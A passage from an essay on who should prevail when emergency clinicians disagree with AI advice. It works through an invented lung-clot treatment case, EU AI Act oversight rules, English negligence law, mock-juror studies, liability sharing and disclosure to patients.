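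Still, their distinctions suggest some quick checks. Dr Parker can confirm in seconds that the scan belongs to this patient, then check whether PE-TER had the earlier bleeding in its data. If it did not, she has a good factual reason to give its advice less weight. If it did, the recommendation already takes in most of her factual objection, and her main reason for departing from it becomes the patient's wishes. She can ask about those in a minute or two.

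The proposal doesn't cover what she should do if these checks leave the question open. A hospital could choose a default in advance for each kind of case, as Copenhagen could have done for its alerts. Pozzi and colleagues warn against a single procedure for all disagreements, but a hospital could heed that warning and still have a rule for small lung clots in stable patients who have bled before. To write such a rule, it would have to decide which harms matter most.

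### Facts and values in the choice of treatment

More facts can settle some disagreements. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel problem and recommends outpatient follow-up. The software reports a high probability of a heart problem and advises admission. This disagreement is about what is wrong with the patient, and cardiac tests could probably settle it.

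No test of that kind can settle the dispute over the lung clot. The invented figures below give the results of each plan for 1,000 patients like this one over three months.

| Invented example | Serious new clots | Major bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 40 | 10 |
| Short course | 25 | 20 |
| Full dose | 15 | 45 |

Dr Parker and PE-TER's designers could accept all six numbers and still disagree, because the best plan depends on how bad a clot is compared with a bleed. If a clot is *w* times as bad as a bleed, the total harm of a plan, counted in bleeds, is

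*w* × (number of clots) + (number of bleeds).

If a patient considers a clot half as bad as a bleed, monitoring does the least harm, with a total of 30, compared with 32.5 for the short course and 52.5 for the full dose. If the patient considers them equally bad, the short course does the least harm, at 45, compared with 50 for monitoring and 60 for the full dose. If the patient considers a clot three times as bad, the full dose does the least harm, at 90, compared with 95 for the short course and 130 for monitoring.

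A factual correction can also change the answer. Suppose PE-TER had no record of the patient's earlier bleeding, which doubles every number in the last column. For a patient who thinks a clot is three times as bad as a bleed, the short course would then do less harm than the full dose (115 against 135). So when Dr Parker objects to the full dose, she should say whether she is correcting the numbers or the value of *w*. She can correct the numbers because of her medical knowledge, but the patient decides *w*.

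PE-TER cannot rank the plans without some value of *w*, even if nobody wrote one down. If its designers trained it only to maximise survival, it would give no weight to a bleed that the patient survives. According to Gundersen and Bærøe, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall warned in 2019 that patients can lose their say, and some of their options, when designers fix values in an AI system. She called for systems that are flexible about values. PE-TER could do this by showing the likely results of each plan and letting the doctor enter what matters most to the patient.

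As Holm argued with his example of Hannah, no prediction settles the choice of treatment without the patient's values. Better predictions would improve the numbers in the table, but they would not give PE-TER any more right to choose *w*.

Starke and colleagues suggest that software should signal a "scope boundary" when its recommendation lacks something that only the patient can provide. PE-TER could display a line saying that it has no information about the patient's wishes. That would remind Dr Parker to ask, though in a busy department she might soon stop noticing a line that appeared with every recommendation.

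Gundersen and Bærøe set demanding conditions for shared decision-making. Doctors must understand the patient's condition and the options, trust the source of their evidence, understand the benefits and harms, and explain them clearly enough for the patient to take part. Gundersen and Bærøe think opaque AI threatens all of these conditions. But if trials had produced a table like the one above, Dr Parker could explain the benefits and harms without knowing how PE-TER had ranked the plans.

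The patient has already expressed worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences. Those worries are important evidence of the patient's values, but they are not a refusal. The patient may worry even more about another clot after hearing how likely one is. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement with an AI system. Dr Parker has a strong reason to do so here, because the two recommendations protect against different harms and the patient can say which harm matters more to them. She still has to check the factual questions herself, such as whether PE-TER allowed for the earlier bleeding, because the patient cannot settle them.

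### When nobody knows the patient's values

Suppose the same patient arrives too confused to answer, with no relatives and no written instructions. This gives PE-TER no more authority, because it has no information about the patient's wishes either. Its value of *w* comes from its designers or from the data they chose. Dr Parker's feelings are no better a guide. She may mind causing a bleed with her prescription more than failing to prevent a clot, but the patient may see no difference.

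She could instead rely on surveys of what similar patients want. Suppose half of them consider a clot half as bad as a bleed, and the other half consider it three times as bad. Based on the original table, the average total harm across the two groups is 80 for monitoring, 64 for the short course and 71 for the full dose. The short course is therefore the best choice for a patient whose values are unknown, even though it is not the best for either group.

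This gives Dr Parker a better reason to choose the middle option than wanting to compromise with PE-TER. But the reason depends on the figures. If 35 patients on the short course had a serious new clot instead of 25, its average harm would rise to 81, and the full dose would be best.

Dr Parker's choice need not be final. She can start treatment if a monitored patient gets worse, and stop it if a treated patient starts to bleed, though either change may come too late. The patient may become clear-headed after a few hours, or the hospital may find a relative. Dr Parker's first decision therefore only has to cover the time until someone can say what the patient would want. Even a good record for complete courses of treatment would be weak evidence about whether a stable patient can safely wait that long.

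## Who answers for following or overriding the advice

Dr Parker chooses the treatment for the lung clot, whatever PE-TER recommends. If the patient bleeds on the full dose, or has another clot without it, Dr Parker will have to account for her choice to the patient, to her employer and perhaps to a court. Most official guidance on medical AI assumes that the clinician makes the final decision and bears most of the responsibility. Both are harder to justify when the clinician has only seconds or minutes to decide.

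### Rules that give clinicians the last word

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decline to use it in a given case, or stop it. They must also be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

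These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision covers systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital that buys an ECG network in 2027 could therefore use it for years even if it does not comply with Article 14. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for software that classifies emergency calls or triages emergency patients, which the Act lists separately.

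In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's full scope, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the EU's Council and Parliament decided against it in May 2026. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a pending revision of EU device law could still limit how far the Act applies to these devices.

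Other guidance has no legal force but takes a similar position. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health lists protecting autonomy as the first of six principles, meaning that people should stay in control of medical decisions. Under the American Medical Association's 2024 principles, a human should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene in a medical decision or override the software, and physicians should apply their own judgement earlier when the potential harm is greater.

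The Montreal Declaration is a set of ethical principles for AI that the University of Montreal launched in 2018. It calls for a human to make the final decision on matters that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, but only "where time and circumstance permit".

### An override with seconds to use it

The Montreal wording allows for emergencies in which waiting for a person would do more harm than letting a machine act. Few of the cases so far are like that. A dispatcher in Copenhagen can ignore an alert in less than a second, so there is always time for a human decision, but the dispatcher doesn't have time to find out whether ignoring the alert is wise. The Declaration also calls for the human decision to be free and informed, and an emergency may not leave time for an informed one.

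The power to override advice helps patients only if clinicians can tell bad advice from good. Suppose a clinician and an adviser disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the adviser is right about 60 of them. The clinician will be right 60 times if she never overrides the adviser, but only about 50 times if she overrides half the time at random, so in that case the power to override makes her patients worse off.

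The power is still valuable when an error is obvious within seconds, such as a tracing that belongs to someone else.

For emergencies, the most useful parts of Article 14 may be those hospitals can act on beforehand, such as teaching staff the software's limits. The American Medical Association's advice to use judgement earlier when the stakes are high also fits a service that decides in advance how its dispatchers should respond to alerts.

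The rules also leave open which human makes the final decision. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who thought a sepsis alert was wrong, was at the bedside but could not depart from the protocol without a doctor's approval.

### Following wrong advice

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out how English law would judge these decisions. A doctor is negligent for failing to make a reasonable choice, and a bad outcome alone does not prove that failure. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis. The patient must also prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor's failure caused the harm.

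Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because software fails to flag a brain tumour. Following the software would normally count as reasonable if its use had been recommended by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England. But the doctor's defence is weaker if the software was not designed for such a patient, if its instructions included a warning that it often misses such tumours, or if other signs pointed to a tumour.

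If a doctor knew that Herman's network is unreliable on ECGs with a broadened main spike, and still sent a patient with such an ECG home because of its all-clear, the doctor would have little excuse. The decision would be much easier to defend if only the developer had known about the weakness.

Berz also thinks that a doctor may have to check an unexplained output by conventional means when a life is at stake. In an emergency, this duty can only cover checks the doctor has time for. A court would have to consider what a reasonable doctor could have done in the time available.

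### Overriding correct advice

If a doctor overrides correct advice and the patient is injured, the injury alone does not prove negligence. Berz argues that a doctor who departs from the advice of officially recommended software should have to give a clinical reason, much as with a guideline. For example, the patient may be unlike those the software was designed for, or may have refused the treatment. Unease about computers or a few bad experiences with the software would not be enough.

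English judges weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it and the value of what the defendant was doing. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula, under which someone is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Berz treats the formula as an aid to thought, since English courts do not use it.

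Whether a dispatcher can defend skipping a precaution after an alert depends on the precaution. A Copenhagen dispatcher who did not send a full response could point out that sending one to every alert would mean about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. Failing to ask about the patient's breathing would be much harder to defend.

Doctors expect to be blamed for a bad decision whether they followed the AI's advice or overrode it. ACEP Now (2022), a magazine for American emergency physicians, assumes that the physician is liable for following an incorrect AI recommendation. It adds that disagreeing with a computer's reading of "acute STEMI" can be even harder to defend if the physician is wrong.

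One reason may be that courts see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. Patients sue when something goes wrong, so a court might hear about a cardiac arrest that a dispatcher missed, but not about the many false alerts that dispatchers rightly discounted. A dispatcher who ignored a correct warning looks careless unless the court also learns how often such warnings are false.

Records can therefore decide a case. Berz describes English judgments in which courts drew conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. She argues that courts could do the same to a hospital that did not record what its software advised and how staff responded. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

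### Whether ignoring a better system could be negligent

Berz quotes a 2019 article in which Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require the use of diagnostic machines in some fields once they were demonstrably better than doctors. She disagrees that accuracy alone could create such a duty. In her view, regulators must also have approved the software, a body such as NICE must have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information about how it works and where it fails. A doctor would also need to understand in clinical terms why the software produced a particular output before she could have a duty to follow it.

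When all these conditions hold, Berz thinks courts should expect a doctor to use the software or explain why not. She concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

One of her arguments is that software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the defendant. This fits poorly with the law she describes, which holds defendants to the standard of an ordinary competent doctor and makes no allowance for those who are worse. The argument could help an outstanding cardiologist who reads ECGs better than the software, but not a doctor who reads them badly.

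Her worry about minorities is stronger. Software can do better overall while doing worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups that were scarce in its training data, and a general duty to follow it would harm those patients. That is a good reason to exempt patients from that duty when the software has a poor record, or none, with patients like them. But a hospital would also have to check how well its doctors do with the same patients.

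Berz suggests that highlighted images could help meet the requirement that doctors understand each output, but Holm, like Hatherley and colleagues, doubts that highlights explain much. If highlights are enough, developers can meet the requirement without giving doctors much understanding. Otherwise, doctors may never have a duty to follow a neural network, however many lives that would save.

*Bolitho* could eventually help a patient whose hospital ignored good software, because a common practice is no defence if it has no logical basis. Berz cites a case in which a court examined a failure to refer a patient for available tests when the risk was small but the possible harm was serious. A patient whose blocked artery was missed might similarly object that the hospital relied only on the ST-elevation criterion. Herman's network found at least 71 per cent of the blockages that the criterion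 missed, so it would more likely than not have found this patient's.

The patient would still face two obstacles. Guidelines support the criterion, and following them is strong evidence that a doctor acted reasonably. The patient would also have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm, and courts are reluctant to decide what caused one person's injury from statistics about a group.

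### What mock jurors decide

In American malpractice cases, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might judge a doctor's use of AI. They randomly assigned 2,000 American adults to read one of four scenarios. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every scenario, and participants assessed the doctor's liability.

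When the software recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. The results suggest that jurors consider both standard care and the software's advice, and that they would judge a doctor who departs from both least favourably.

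In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about half sided with the patient if the software had missed it too, compared with nearly three quarters if the software had flagged it. The gap narrowed when participants learned how often the software's flags were wrong. This supports telling courts about an AI adviser's false alarms as well as the warning that the doctor ignored.

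Unlike jurors in a trial, participants in these experiments read a short description alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with others. English courts try medical negligence cases without a jury. The scenarios also involved no emergency, so the results do not show how much allowance jurors would make for lack of time.

If real juries behave similarly, they could push doctors to follow advice even when the doctors think overriding it would be better for the patient. Suppose a doctor thinks that the patient has a 12 per cent risk of harm if she follows the advice and a 10 per cent risk if she overrides it. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and that juries find against half of the doctors who followed the advice and three quarters of those who overrode it. Her risk of losing a case is then 6 per cent if she follows the advice and 7.5 per cent if she overrides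 it, so she is legally safer following advice that she thinks is more dangerous for the patient.

### Blame and answerability

A court decides whether anyone has to pay damages. There are also two moral questions: whether the clinician deserves blame for the harm and whether she owes the patient an explanation.

People normally deserve blame only if they could reasonably have acted differently. A clinician with seconds to decide cannot examine how the software reached its result. If she follows software with a sound record in similar cases, she makes the best choice available, even if the patient is harmed. The Montreal Declaration similarly holds that when a system of proven reliability causes harm while being used as intended, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used it.

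This defence does not cover software with no relevant record, such as the AI Clinician, or a clinician who had time for a simple check and skipped it. It can also protect someone who overrides correct advice for a good reason. Adam Hart would have had a reasonable case for refusing to give fluids to a patient with a dialysis catheter even if she had turned out to need them.

Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, think a good record is not enough. They describe an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department tired, unwell and mildly confused. Triage software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so doctors see other patients first, and a few hours later she goes into septic shock. She turns out to be taking a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the software relied heavily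 on a fast heartbeat as a sign of sepsis. Staff cannot find out why it gave so little weight to her confusion, because the company refuses to disclose how the software works.

Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty. Doctors often do not know why a patient got worse, but they can usually explain how they made their decisions. With opaque software, part of that explanation is missing because of how somebody designed it. They conclude that using such software in high-risk care is presumptively wrong if it foreseeably prevents clinicians from justifying their decisions to patients. They think a meaningful explanation covers the main facts behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the software is for patients like the one being treated.

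As with the ECG network, a clinician can give her reasons for relying on the software without knowing how it works. Those reasons do not explain why the software rated this patient as low risk, and Ibrahim and Hudson think patients are owed that explanation too.

They consider the objection that restricting opaque software could harm patients if that software performs better. They reply that the need for an explanation grows with the risk, so opacity is acceptable in software that schedules appointments but much harder to justify in emergency triage. But accuracy also matters more as the risk grows. If a more explainable system missed more cases of sepsis, some patients would die as a result, so the higher stakes in triage are not enough to decide which system a hospital should choose.

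Lack of time excuses a clinician from examining the software before acting, but there is time to examine it afterwards. If the hospital in the example had kept the patient's data and the same version of the software, it could enter a faster heart rate and see whether the software would then have flagged her. It could also remove the mention of confusion from the record and see whether the score changed. These tests would not reveal the software's whole method, but they could answer much of what the patient wants to know. The hospital can run them only if its contract with the company allows it.

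A clinician may owe the patient an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. For example, a doctor whose patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction still has to explain what happened, and few people would take that as an admission of guilt.

### Moving responsibility to hospitals and developers

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, warn that clinicians who make the final decision may become "liability sinks", absorbing liability for mistakes by developers and hospitals as a heat sink absorbs heat from the rest of a machine. Their team ran mock consultations in which British clinicians used simulated AI advice to decide whether a patient should start insulin or have a caesarean section. The clinicians widely agreed that they would be liable if something went wrong. One asked, "Am I going to put my GMC registration on the line", referring to the General Medical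 Council, which licenses British doctors.

Lawton and colleagues want developers to share liability. British product liability law still follows a European directive from 1985 that fits software badly. The EU has since revised the directive, but the changes do not apply in Britain. Until Britain reforms its law, Lawton and colleagues would allow AI tools to give clinicians information but not recommendations.

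That restriction might not protect emergency doctors much. The message "blockage likely" recommends nothing, but a doctor who sent the patient to a ward would face the same questions in court. Information without a recommendation may also take longer to use. The clinicians in the study generally preferred it, but they were making decisions that could wait.

The term "liability sink" also needs some qualification in Britain. When a National Health Service hospital doctor is negligent, the hospital's state-backed indemnity normally pays the damages. The doctor still faces an investigation, the possible loss of a licence and the patient's anger, and making developers pay would not remove these.

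The best argument for sharing responsibility is that different people control different causes of harm. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose the threshold for its sepsis alerts, and no nurse on the ward could change it. The developer may be the only one who knows that software performs badly on some tracings. Hart's hospital wrote a protocol that called for a large dose of fluids. If a hospital requires staff to act on an alert, it is unfair to blame a nurse for obeying or to punish one for pointing out a danger the protocol overlooked. Under American Medical Association policy, whoever mandates the use of AI should bear the liability if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk.

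Clinicians would still be responsible for what they can control, such as looking at the patient. Lawton and colleagues do not propose to exempt them, and a clinician with no responsibility would have less reason to catch an obvious error.

It may sometimes be impossible to prove whose mistake caused the harm. Berz therefore suggests that some fields might need a no-fault scheme, which compensates injured patients without deciding who was at fault. The World Health Organization's guidance raises the same possibility. Patients would not have to prove how opaque software went wrong, but hospitals and developers would have less reason to improve it unless their payments into the scheme rose with the number of injuries.

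### What to tell the patient

Berz thinks patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. If a doctor knows that software works less well for a group the patient belongs to, the law may require the doctor to disclose the higher risk of a wrong diagnosis. The law would not require disclosure merely because the software had never been tested on that group. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion, partly because learning that the clinician and the software disagreed could worry the patient.

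In an emergency, the doctor may have time to say only a sentence or two. One of them should mention an AI reading that contradicts the usual test, as it did for the woman whose ECG did not meet the ST criterion. A caller reporting a cardiac arrest needs CPR instructions, and it would be wrong to delay them to explain the software.

England's legal Duty of Candour requires health care providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and explain the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson note that it does not require certainty. In their sepsis example, the hospital could tell the patient that software had rated her risk as low, that her medicine had probably hidden a warning sign, and that staff had delayed a senior review because of the rating. The hospital should also admit what it could not find out and why, even if the reason was the company's secrecy.

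The same duty ought to cover overrides. A patient harmed after a doctor rejected a correct warning has as much interest in knowing what the AI advised as one whose doctor followed bad advice. Hospitals may be tempted to leave out the warning because it makes a claim against them easier.

### Whose judgement people want to prevail

For *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), McLennan, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 844 new medical students in Munich in October 2019, 92 per cent of those they approached. They asked who should prevail when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment.

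| Whose judgement to follow | Students who agreed |
|---|---|
| The physician's | 82.5% |
| Whichever the patient chooses | 30.5% |
| The algorithm's | 8.4% |

The students rated each answer separately, so some agreed with more than one. In the same survey, 93.5 per cent thought doctors should always tell patients when they use AI, and 97 per cent wanted legal rules on liability.

The public also seems wary. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. But the question did not cover what should happen when the provider and the AI disagree.

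These answers show that AI would need more than a good record to win people's trust, but they are weak evidence about who should decide in an emergency. The students had a median age of 19 and almost no clinical experience, and two thirds did not feel well informed about medical AI. They answered three years before ChatGPT appeared. They were also asked about treatment, where a patient's values can justify rejecting accurate advice, and were not told how much time the physician had. Students who would trust a physician to choose a treatment might answer differently about a dispatcher deciding in seconds whether a stranger's heart has stopped.
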